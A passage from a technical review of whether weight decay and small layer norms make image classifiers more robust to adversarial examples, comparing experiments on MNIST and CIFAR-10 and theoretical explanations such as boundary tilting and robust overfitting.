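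An example with two inputs and two features shows the amplification. Let both columns of the first batch be the same vector of length 1, and let the columns a and b of the second batch also have length 1 but differ by a tiny angle. Every layer applies the same 30° rotation, which replaces a and b with

0.87a + 0.5b and 0.87b − 0.5a

Since a and b nearly coincide, the first new column has length 1.37 and the second only 0.37. Dividing the second by 0.37 magnifies its small deviation, and the angle between the columns doubles. An angle that starts at a millionth of a radian reaches about 46° after 20 layers. The two batches were about 0.0000007 apart at the input and are at least 0.56 apart at the output, roughly 800,000 times as far.

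Weight decay can't prevent this. Dividing every weight matrix by 100 would leave all the outputs the same, because normalisation cancels the factor.

Soleymani and colleagues also show that the network's actual robustness suffers, not just its certificates. They add a final linear layer of Frobenius norm 1 to turn the network into a two-class classifier. One of the inputs then has a margin that doesn't shrink with depth, yet an exponentially small change flips its label.

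### How far the theorem applies to trained networks

The theorem describes a worst case, with weights chosen to produce it. Soleymani and colleagues built such networks with two features and confirmed that the distance between the constructed inputs grew exponentially with depth. For random pairs of nearby inputs in the same networks, the median and 95th percentile of the growth stayed nearly flat as depth increased. The result therefore shows that small weight norms don't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant in a normalised network, but it doesn't show that training produces weights like the constructed ones.

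The normalisation in the theorem is also computed from the input batch, which the attacker changes. A deployed classifier normally uses fixed averages, which the attacker can't influence, but the growth can remain. If every layer in the example above keeps the divisors 1.37 and 0.37, the network becomes linear and still doubles the input (1, 3.73) at each layer. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least 2^m for m layers, although every weight matrix has spectral norm 1. This requires the two features to have been nearly identical in the data that determined the averages.

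Soleymani and colleagues looked for evidence of the same mechanism in trained networks. An image can be treated as a matrix of pixels, and a few singular values often account for most of its energy (the sum of the squared singular values). In CIFAR-10 images, most of the energy lies in the first few of 32 components. Independent noise in every pixel makes such a matrix full-rank, while noise that changes only the singular values adds no new directions. Soleymani and colleagues predicted that independent pixel noise would do more damage to networks with batch normalisation.

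The experiments used a pretrained ResNet56 for CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They compared noise in the singular values with independent noise by pixel, row and column. All the types of noise had matching energy before pixels were clipped to the permitted range. Noise in the singular values reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much less than the other kinds did.

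This agrees with the prediction, but it could have other causes. Changing the singular values reweights patterns already in the image, whereas pixel noise adds fine detail that convolutional filters may respond to strongly with or without normalisation. All the networks in this comparison use batch normalisation, so it can't separate that response from the effect of normalisation. The theorem also concerns the rank of a batch, as a matrix whose rows are different inputs. The experiments change the rank of a single image, and a low-rank image doesn't imply a low-rank batch.

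## Does weight decay improve adversarial robustness in experiments?

The effect of weight decay depends on the training method. In ordinary training, strong weight decay has made a linear classifier considerably more robust, but deep image classifiers have gained little or no robustness from it. In adversarial training, moderate weight decay adds about five points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, partly because the network becomes more accurate in general.

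### A linear classifier for 3s and 7s

The best result for weight decay comes from a very simple model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell the 3s in MNIST from the 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified test images, and 99% after a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.25. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) took this as their baseline in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* and tried to improve the model's robustness with weight decay.

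Logistic regression computes a single score f(x) = w · x + b and picks the class by its sign. The attack moves this score by ε times ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, a correctly classified image is therefore safe exactly when

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ > ε

No ℓ∞ attack on a linear model is stronger than this one, so a weak attack can't have made the model look more robust than it is. Shrinking w and b by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so weight decay can only help here by changing the weights relative to each other and to the bias.

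Suppose every image has two pixels, with values (0.5, 0.05) in one class and (−0.5, −0.05) in the other. The weights (1, 0) give a score of 0.5 and a safe radius of 0.5. The weights (1, 10) give a higher score of 1, but ‖w‖₁ is 11, so the radius is only 0.09. Both classifiers are always right on clean images, but the second is much easier to fool because it relies heavily on a pixel that hardly differs between the classes.

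Galloway and colleagues avoided this by starting from weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7, which are large only where the two digits differ. They then trained the classifier with an L2 penalty of strength 0.05. They also trained classifiers from random weights with a much stronger penalty, and one on images perturbed by the attack itself:

| Classifier | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
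|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7 | about 5.2% | about 60% |
| The same start, trained with L2 penalty of 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

The headline result is a drop in error from 99% to 59%, but the starting weights alone account for 39 of these 40 points. The random start is a fairer test of weight decay, and there the L2 penalty lowered the error by 35 points. Galloway and colleagues report that even from scratch, training with an L2 penalty ends up close to the difference of the two averages. They attribute this to the penalty's effect on the scale of the scores inside the loss, which makes correctly classified images count for more.

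An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute weights instead of their squares, did better still, reducing the error under attack to 25% at a strength of 32. This makes sense because an ℓ∞ attack moves the score in proportion to that sum.

The attack is large, at a quarter of the full pixel range, and Galloway and colleagues note that some images attacked at this size are ambiguous even to people. Still, an error of 59% or 64% is poor. The two classes are about equally common, so a classifier that always answered "3" would have an error of about 50% under any attack. The L2 penalty made the baseline more robust, but it was still unreliable at this attack size.

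Galloway and colleagues nevertheless preferred weight decay to adversarial training, because setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to their maximum value reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to chance, while the classifier with the L2 penalty held up reasonably well. However, they chose these pixels by looking at the weights of the adversarially trained classifier and of one with an L1 penalty, so the comparison may favour the L2 classifier.

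### Deep networks with ordinary training

Liang and Huang found no comparable benefit in deep networks. They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with SGD and attacked them with AutoAttack. At the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and also at 4/255, robust accuracy was essentially zero at every decay strength. To see any differences at all, they had to lower the budget to 1/255, which is a single brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image. The table gives robust accuracy at that budget, with clean accuracy in brackets:

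| Decay strength | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX-200MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% (90.4%) | 37.0% (93.2%) | 35.7% (93.1%) | 34.8% (91.8%) |
| 0.00001 | 60.3% (90.2%) | 40.9% (92.7%) | 34.8% (92.4%) | 31.0% (91.3%) |
| 0.0001 | 60.6% (90.1%) | 33.9% (93.1%) | 37.0% (93.0%) | 30.0% (92.3%) |
| 0.001 | 60.5% (91.7%) | 33.7% (94.1%) | 32.8% (93.9%) | 30.3% (94.4%) |
| 0.01 | 56.3% (91.6%) | 28.2% (94.3%) | 23.5% (94.2%) | 23.7% (93.6%) |

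With a decay of 0.01, all four networks were more accurate on clean images than without decay, but less accurate under attack, by between 3.9 points (VGG-11) and 12.2 points (SENet-18). Liang and Huang also tracked the layer norms during training and confirmed that suitably strong regularisation reduced them in the convolutional and fully connected layers. Smaller norms therefore accompanied lower robustness, the opposite of what the four-step argument predicts.

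Liang and Huang report a single figure for each setting, so the smaller differences in the table are probably noise. The most favourable result for weight decay is the rise from 37.0% to 40.9% in ResNet-18 at a strength of 0.00001. But with their learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128 images, a decay this weak would shrink a weight by only about 3% over the whole of training if nothing else acted on it. The choice of test images doesn't explain the rise either, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is about half a point. The more likely explanation is that two training runs of the same network can differ by several points at this attack size. The drop at a strength of 0.01 is more credible, because it appears in all four architectures and exceeds 8 points in three of them.

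Decay can't be made much stronger than this. At a decay of 0.1, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell to 53.4% and its robust accuracy to 14.5%, while SENet-18's clean accuracy was only 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

Liang and Huang tried two other ways of reducing the norms. Singular value clipping caps a layer's singular values at a chosen limit. Norm decay, their own method, adds the layers' ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norms to the loss. At a strength of 0.01, both versions of norm decay lowered robust accuracy in all four networks. In ResNet-18, it fell to 24.5% and 20.0%. Clipping gave mixed results. A limit of 0.5 lowered robust accuracy in every network, but the much tighter limit of 0.1 gave ResNet-18 its highest robust accuracy of any setting, 44.1%, with a clean accuracy of 91.9%. These results therefore don't show that small norms always do harm. Liang and Huang conclude that norm regularisation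 is ineffective against attacks and may slightly hurt.

Batch normalisation might explain the lack of benefit, since it can undo a reduction in the weights before it. Liang and Huang saw signs of this in some runs, where the norms of the normalisation layers grew sharply as those of the other layers shrank. They therefore repeated the norm decay experiments with the norms of the normalisation layers capped at 5. This controlled the norms of all layers, but robust accuracy was still about the same as without regularisation (34.3% for ResNet-18 with ℓ∞ norm decay of 0.001, for example). Growth in the normalisation layers therefore can't be the only reason smaller weights failed to help.

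A more recent test is consistent with these 2020 results. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied why adversarially trained networks respond to only a few pixels of an image. To rule out weight decay as the cause, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several decay strengths and no adversarial training. Weight decay alone produced no robustness against their attacks.

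Lunk and colleagues also trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer of 4,096 units and no normalisation, to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training with and without weight decay, adversarial training, and a related method that penalises how much the score can rise or fall near each training image. The last two methods gave higher accuracy under attack than ordinary training with or without weight decay. Because the network is shallow and unnormalised, weight decay had a better chance of improving robustness here than in ResNet-18. However, the decay strength was only about 0.0003, far below the values that helped the linear classifier.

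Some indirect evidence suggests that weight decay does improve robustness. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) studies local complexity, the number of linear pieces that a ReLU network has near its data. Late in training, local complexity drops and robustness to adversarial examples improves, on CIFAR-10 as well as in simpler settings. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, trained on part of MNIST, local complexity dropped earlier when weight decay was stronger. If the drop causes the gain in robustness, stronger weight decay should also make that gain come earlier. But the MNIST experiment doesn't report robust accuracy for each decay strength, so it doesn't test the most important link, between weight decay and robustness.

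### The layer norms of robust networks

If small norms were necessary for robustness, robust networks should have them. To test this, Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three forms of adversarial training: the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the network's scores for an image and for its perturbed copy. They then computed the ℓ∞ norm of every layer.

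The size of a network's weights doesn't indicate how well it resists attacks. The adversarially trained networks had weight norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. The difference was especially clear in ResNet-18 and SENet-18, where the adversarially trained versions were also far more robust to perturbations of 8/255.

By contrast, Yang and colleagues measured a far smaller local Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 for their adversarially trained network than for their ordinary one. The two papers used different networks and settings, but together they suggest that adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive around real images without reducing its layer norms. This is consistent with step 2 of the four-step argument, because the product of the layer norms is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

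Liang and Huang's comparison of norms may be confounded by the learning rate. They used a rate of 0.1 for adversarial training, ten times the rate in their decay experiments. In layers followed by batch normalisation, larger gradient steps increase the weight norms more. If the ordinary networks kept the lower rate, this may account for some of the difference in norms. That would weaken the finding that robust networks have larger norms, but it wouldn't show that robust networks need smaller ones.

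### Weight decay in adversarial training

Weight decay improves robustness when combined with adversarial training. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a 28-layer residual network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at six decay strengths. In a second series, they added 500,000 images from another collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier. They trained two networks per setting, kept the one that did better on validation images, and tested it against a combination of strong attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

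| Decay strength | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.69% | 45.74% | 88.82% | 53.58% |
| 0.00005 | 84.95% | 49.34% | 90.98% | 56.31% |
| 0.0001 | 85.04% | 50.72% | 89.99% | 57.40% |
| 0.0005 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 0.001 | 85.16% | 50.44% | 90.61% | 58.41% |
| 0.005 | 79.47% | 47.61% | 86.60% | 55.10% |

The usual weight decay of 0.0005 gave the highest robust accuracy, though 0.001 did equally well with extra images. Removing decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points without the extra images and 4.83 with them. These differences are well beyond chance, since robust accuracy varied by only ±0.23 points across ten networks that Gowal and colleagues trained at the standard setting. By the same measure, results without the extra images were hardly distinguishable across the tenfold range from 0.0001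 to 0.001.

Part of the gain comes from higher clean accuracy, since a network that classifies more clean images correctly usually has higher robust accuracy too. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. In the first series, this share was 58% without decay and 60% with a decay of 0.0005. If it had stayed at 58%, the rise in clean accuracy would have added 3.6 of the 5.1 points. In the series with extra images, the share rose from 60% to 64%, and the rise in clean accuracy accounts for only 1.3 of the 4.8 points. Weight decay therefore also makes correct predictions harder to overturn, especially with plenty of data.

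The same calculation gives the opposite result for ordinary training. In Liang and Huang's ResNet-18, the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under an attack of size 1/255 fell from 40% without weight decay to 30% with a weight decay of 0.01.

Gowal and colleagues didn't measure Lipschitz constants or margins, so their results don't show why decay helps. Decay may help by reducing robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on test images late in training while still rising on training images. They reduced this problem by keeping the version of each network that was most robust on validation images, but the five-point gap remained.

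In other experiments, adversarial training was much more sensitive to the exact strength of weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a slightly different weight decay can lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 7%. Pang, Yang and colleagues were concerned about comparisons between defences, because papers proposing new methods had used very different basic settings. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points, about a fifth of the drop from removing weight decay. If one group trains with weight decay and another without it, the difference in their results could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better method.

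*Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a detailed example for a network design called DS-Net, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Decay strength | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 82.50% | 48.28% |
| 0.0004 | 85.00% | 49.69% |
| 0.0005 | 85.39% | 54.14% |
| 0.0006 | 84.06% | 52.67% |
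| 0.0007 | 83.75% | 49.69% |

Raising weight decay from 0.0004 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under attack by 4.5 points, nearly as much as Gowal and colleagues gained by going from no decay to 0.0005. Such a sharp peak is hard to reconcile with their flat results between 0.0001 and 0.001, though the two studies used different architectures and attacks. The peak is also exactly at the value the paper used in its other experiments, so its other training settings may suit that value better than nearby ones. Without the spread across runs, we can't tell how much of the peak would reappear if the experiment were repeated.

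If the best strength varies this much, a fixed value may not be ideal even within one training run. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) proposes adjusting the strength during training to make networks more robust. If this works, it would show that weight decay needs careful tuning, but not that a smaller Lipschitz constant is the reason robustness improves.

Galloway and colleagues also appear to have used adversarial training with and without weight decay, on CIFAR-10. Their network had only four layers and about 185,000 parameters, with no biases or batch normalisation. After 50 epochs of ordinary training, they trained it for another 200 on images perturbed by PGD by up to 8/255. They then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a range of perturbation sizes. Below 16/255, an L2 penalty of 0.001 usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points, with a maximum of 6.8 at 5/255.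 Above 16/255, the network without the penalty did better, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

They also tried an attack not used in training, swapping randomly chosen pixel values within an image. Weight decay helped at every share of swapped values they tested. With 26% swapped, the small network with decay still had 63.1% accuracy, compared with 31.7% for the much larger adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. This comparison mixes the effect of decay with those of size, depth and architecture. Random swaps are also a much weaker test than a search for the worst change, and they measure tolerance to noise more than adversarial robustness.

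### Why the results differ

The experimental results are most consistent when grouped by training method. In every experiment with adversarial training, either some weight decay worked better than none, or a well-chosen strength worked better than a poorly chosen one. The results conflict mainly within ordinary training, where weight decay helped a linear classifier but not deep networks.

One reason is the strength of the penalty. The linear classifier still classified 96% of clean images correctly with an L2 penalty of 3.25, whereas deep networks in Liang and Huang's experiments were already failing at 0.1. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Galloway and colleagues' formula penalises the length of the weight vector, not its square. But a linear classifier can lose fine detail and still tell a 3 from a 7, while a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes can't simplify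 its weights as much and stay accurate. The strong regularisation that moved the linear classifier's boundary may therefore not be usable in deep networks on harder tasks.

Comparing decay strengths is also misleading when learning rates differ, since the shrinkage per step in SGD depends on both. Liang and Huang used a decay of 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.01, which initially shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step, and ordinary networks became easier to fool at 1/255. Gowal and colleagues' decay of 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1 gives the same initial shrinkage, yet adversarially trained networks did about as well at 8/255 as with the best setting. The harm in ordinary training is therefore unlikely to come from excessive shrinkage alone. Weight decay influences which solution the network reaches, but the training loss rewards robustness only in adversarial training.

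Whether weight decay appears to affect robustness depends on the size of the attack. In Liang and Huang's tests, every result at 8/255 was zero, which alone would have suggested that weight decay makes no difference, but at 1/255 it made results up to 12 points worse. In Galloway and colleagues' small network, weight decay helped below 16/255 and hurt above it. Testing at a single attack size therefore can't establish which of two networks is more robust in general.

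A weak attack can make a network trained without weight decay look more robust than it is. Gradient attacks often follow the slope of the log-loss, which becomes extremely flat when the network is very confident. For two classes and a margin of 110, the slope with respect to the margin is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The attack then has no direction to follow and fails, although a small change to the input might well flip the prediction. This is a form of gradient masking. Dividing all the scores by 10 would leave every prediction the same, but the slope would be about 0.00002, and the attack would work again. Weight decay keeps scores small, so it makes this kind of failure less likely.

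This problem probably doesn't explain Liang and Huang's result, because AutoAttack also uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and a search that needs no gradients. It also doesn't explain the gains that Galloway and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, because this kind of masking would have favoured the network without decay. But weak attacks remain a concern wherever the only test is a short run of PGD. Gowal and colleagues report that a network trained with another adversarial training method had 71.08% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD but 60.63% against their stronger attacks. That gap of more than 10 points is larger than any difference in accuracy between decay strengths in the DS-Net table, which uses the same kind of 20-step attack.

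Depth and normalisation are harder to separate. In a deep network with batch normalisation, weight decay acts largely through the effective learning rate. The linear classifier and Galloway and colleagues' small network have no batch normalisation, and weight decay helped both. That fits an explanation based on normalisation, but both models are also much shallower than Liang and Huang's, and the small network had adversarial training as well. Weight decay didn't make Lunk and colleagues' unnormalised frog-and-ship network robust, which suggests that removing normalisation isn't enough, at least with a weak penalty. None of these experiments trained the same deep network with and without normalisation, over a wide range of decay strengths and with several runs at each setting, as would be needed to separate the causes.

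## What else could connect small weights with robustness?

Weight decay made a linear classifier and several adversarially trained networks more robust, but a lower Lipschitz constant may not be the reason. The penalty also changes how much each training image counts in the loss, shrinks weights that no training image affects, and limits overfitting. However, some theorems about two-layer networks show that training without explicit regularisation favours solutions that have small weights for their margin but are easy to fool.

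### How the length of the weight vector changes the loss

For a linear classifier with score w · x + b, let d(x) be the signed distance from x to the decision boundary. Then

w · x + b = ‖w‖ · d(x)

If the label y is 1 or −1, y · d(x) is positive for a correctly classified point and negative for a misclassified one, and the log-loss is

log(1 + e^(−‖w‖ · y · d(x)))

Multiplying w and b by the same number leaves the boundary where it is, but it changes how the loss is spread over the training points. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, work out the two extremes:

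- If ‖w‖ is large, the loss is close to ‖w‖ · max(−y · d(x), 0). Correctly classified points contribute almost nothing, so training only reduces how far the misclassified points lie on the wrong side.
- If ‖w‖ is small, the loss is close to log 2 − ½ · ‖w‖ · y · d(x). Every point contributes, so training increases the average distance of all points from the boundary.

An L2 penalty keeps ‖w‖ small and so moves training towards the second case. When the two classes are equally common, the bias cancels out of the average distance, which becomes

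½ · ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ · cos θ

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, and θ, which Tanay and Griffin call the tilting angle, is the angle between w and the line joining the means. The average distance is greatest at θ = 0, where the boundary is perpendicular to that line.

Suppose the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the points scatter around them with standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. One boundary uses only the second coordinate, and the other has w along the difference between the means:

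| | Second coordinate only | Along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting angle | 84° | 0° |
| Distance from each class mean to the boundary | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | almost 100% | 84% |
| Log-loss with ‖w‖ = 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Log-loss with ‖w‖ = 100 | 0.00007 | 8.1 |

The tilted boundary has by far the lower loss when the weight vectors are long, but the higher loss when they are short. The distances depend only on the direction of w, so weight decay helps here by changing that direction.

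Whether the turn makes the classifier more robust depends on the size of the attack. Under ℓ₂ changes of up to 0.2, robust accuracy is about 0% for the tilted boundary and 79% for the other. Under changes of up to 0.05, the tilted boundary still classifies almost every point correctly, while the other classifies 83% correctly.

Tanay and Griffin suspect that boundaries tilt because training overfits a few noisy points. They introduced the idea of tilting in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), where they showed that if the data hardly vary in some direction, any boundary can be tilted to lie arbitrarily close to the data and still perform very similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues instead explain adversarial examples by tiny changes that add up over many inputs, but the example above has only two inputs.

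To test the idea, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with a slightly different loss, on every pair of MNIST digits at 81 regularisation strengths. Training error was lowest with weak regularisation, average distance was greatest with strong regularisation, and test error was lowest in between. Whether strong tilting occurred depended on how hard the digits were to separate, as shown by comparing the classifiers for 7s and 9s with those for 0s and 1s. At the highest strengths, some classifiers made very many errors because the average distance doesn't depend on the bias. Béthune and colleagues' classifiers with a very low temperature made many errors for the same reason.

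### Scaling the loss and shifting it

Adversarial training changes the same formula in a different place. For a linear classifier, the worst ℓ₂ change of size ε moves each point straight towards the boundary, so Galloway and colleagues write the loss as

log(1 + e^(−‖w‖ · (y · d(x) − ε)))

Weight decay scales the distances inside the loss, while adversarial training shifts them by the attack size ε, which has no equivalent in weight decay. If the weight vector w has length 100, a correctly classified point at distance 0.1 from the decision boundary has a score of 10. The slope of the loss there is only 0.00005, so the point hardly influences training. Adversarial training with ε = 0.2 changes the score to −10, where the slope is almost 1. Weight decay that shortened w to length 1 would raise the slope to 0.48. Adversarial training keeps such points influential however long w becomes, whereas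 weight decay does so only if it keeps w short.

Galloway and colleagues nevertheless consider weight decay the sounder method. If ε is larger than most points' distance from the boundary, the shift puts nearly all the data on the wrong side, and their logistic regression for telling 3s from 7s failed to train at ε = 0.5. Very strong weight decay causes underfitting but not this instability. They expect the two methods to complement each other when attacks are small, which is consistent with the gains from weight decay in adversarial training.

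For ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training subtracts ε · ‖w‖₁ from each score, so it resembles an L1 penalty more than an L2 penalty. It still differs from a separate L1 penalty, which always applies in full, because the subtracted term hardly affects the loss when a prediction is correct and very confident. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies more generally which penalty suits which kind of attack on linear models. On this reasoning, there is no particular reason to expect the L2 norm in weight decay to give robustness against ℓ∞ attacks.

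Galloway and colleagues also reject the usual Lipschitz argument. They argue that the Lipschitz constant matters only through its effect on the loss during training, because it depends on the scale of the scores. They group weight decay with adversarial training, label smoothing (which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values) and penalties on large scores as "output regularizers". If they are right, penalising large scores directly should give much of the benefit of weight decay.

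### From linear classifiers to networks

A ReLU network is linear near any given image, so the same formula holds locally, with the length of the gradient in place of ‖w‖:

f(x) = ‖∇f(x)‖ · d(x)

Here d(x) is the distance to the boundary that the network would have if the local linear piece extended forever. The Lipschitz constant also limits the gradient, but the gradient has a different role in this argument. A small gradient during training makes correctly classified images count for more, which may move the boundary away from them.

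Tanay and Griffin tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, which they trained on MNIST with a weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.1. The stronger decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. They then changed one image of each digit until each network assigned it to a chosen wrong class with a probability of about 95%. These changes were larger for the network with strong decay and looked more like parts of digits. Tanay and Griffin had first rescaled both networks' scores to give the same median confidence on test images, so a difference in overall scale can't explain the result. But they changed only ten images and didn't measure robust accuracy.

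They found that weight decay helped less as models became more non-linear. A plausible reason is that the real boundary of a deep network can bend towards an image just outside the linear piece containing that image. The local distance d(x) is then a poor guide to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Liang and Huang's results are also evidence against loss scaling as a general explanation, because weight decay did not make their convolutional networks more robust. Batch normalisation alone can't account for this, since weight decay can still reduce the scores through the unnormalised final layer.

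Tilting can be measured in deep networks. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) takes pairs of training images from different predicted classes. At a random point on the line between them, it computes the cosine of the angle between that line and the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. A small cosine means strong tilting. In adversarially trained networks, thicker boundaries, across which the prediction changes more gradually, were associated with less tilting. Measuring this cosine in ordinarily trained networks at several strengths of weight decay would test the loss-scaling explanation directly.

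### Directions in which the data don't vary

Tilting involves directions in which the data vary only slightly. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) consider the extreme case, where the data don't vary at all in some directions. Suppose the second pixel is 0 in every training image, and a hidden unit starts with random weights of 0.1 and 0.7 for the first two pixels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's weights is a combination of the training images, so it is 0 for the second pixel's weight. Training may change the 0.1 to 3, but the 0.7 remains. That weight has no effect on real images, but it lets an attacker change the unit's output by changing the second pixel.

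In their general setting, the inputs have d dimensions and all the data lie in a linear subspace, which leaves ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it. The network has m hidden units, of which k are on at the input in question. Training changes only the first layer, whose weights start with variance 1/d, while the output weights stay at ±1/√m. With high probability, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data then has length at least

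√(kℓ / (2md))

With 784 inputs, data in a 100-dimensional subspace and half the units on, the slope is 0.47. If that slope continued, a change of length about 2 would cancel a score of 1. By comparison, an image with entries of size 1 has length 28. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single direction can flip the prediction for any input in the subspace, but their proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which allows at most three hidden units in this example. They regard this condition as a limitation of their proof.

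An L2 penalty removes the leftover weights. As with dead neurons, no loss gradient opposes it, so each step multiplies them by 1 − αλ′. After T steps, the perpendicular part of the gradient is at most

(1 − αλ′)^T · √(2kℓ / (md))

If this shrinks by 0.005% per step, it takes about 74,000 steps to fall below 1/√784, or 0.036. That is 157 passes through MNIST in batches of 128. Starting from smaller random weights has the same effect without a penalty.

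This route comes closest to the original argument. Smaller weights make the network less sensitive without reducing its margins, because the leftover weights contribute nothing to the scores of real images. Batch normalisation after the first layer wouldn't cancel the effect, since the leftover weights shrink relative to the trained ones. However, the result limits only the slope at the data, and only in perpendicular directions, so it doesn't rule out adversarial examples.

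Melamed and colleagues tested L2 regularisation only on tiny datasets: 7 points on a line in a plane, and 25 points on a plane in three-dimensional space. In both cases, the penalty moved the decision boundary further from the data in the direction perpendicular to the line or plane. For larger inputs, they instead varied the size of the initial first-layer weights. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions and attacked the network with PGD. Smaller initial weights made it more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks perpendicular to the data subspace, but had almost no effect on its robustness to attacks within that subspace.

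Real images fit the assumption only roughly. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. The remaining dimensions contain some variation, so their weights receive gradients, and the boundary may tilt along them. The effect is probably weaker still in convolutional networks, because a unit with a 3 × 3 kernel on a colour image has only 27 weights, and small image patches probably vary at least a little in all 27 directions.

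### Robust overfitting

Weight decay might also help in adversarial training because it limits robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy drops late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured this drop on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Similar drops occurred with ℓ₂ attacks and with TRADES.

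To see whether standard remedies would prevent it, they trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with each of them, at the best setting they could find. Cutout hides a patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The extra images had labels from an ordinary classifier. The table gives robust accuracy at the end of training and at the best point during it:

| Method | End of training | Best point |
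|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra images | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |

Even at its best strength, the L2 penalty left a drop of 8.8 points. Rice and colleagues report that neither penalty eliminated robust overfitting unless it was so strong that the network underfitted. Stopping training early, when accuracy on 1,000 held-out images peaked, worked much better than any penalty alone.

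Rice and colleagues found that combining the L2 penalty with early stopping gave only 0.3 points more than early stopping alone. Gowal and colleagues lost about 5 points when they removed weight decay, even though they also selected the best version of each network. The two results are compatible if Rice and colleagues' standard set-up already included moderate weight decay, as is common.

Too much capacity doesn't fully explain robust overfitting either. Rice and colleagues varied the width of their networks and found that robustness dropped late in training at every width, yet the widest networks were still the most robust. This makes it less likely that weight decay helps merely by making the network effectively smaller. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* proposes a method designed to keep the loss and the penalty in balance. If a fixed penalty fails because this balance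 shifts during training, the adaptive method could work better than the L2 result in the table suggests.

### Small weights that make a network fragile

Gradient methods favour certain solutions even without weight decay, a tendency known as implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved a precise version for ReLU networks without skip connections or normalisation, trained with the log-loss in infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies all the training data correctly with a small enough loss, the direction of its weight vector θ approaches a candidate solution of this problem:

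minimise ½ · ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The maximum-margin problem minimises the same sum of squared weights as an L2 penalty. A candidate solution to this problem satisfies the first-order conditions that the best solution must satisfy, but it may not be the best. The actual weights keep growing during training, so they are small only relative to the margin.

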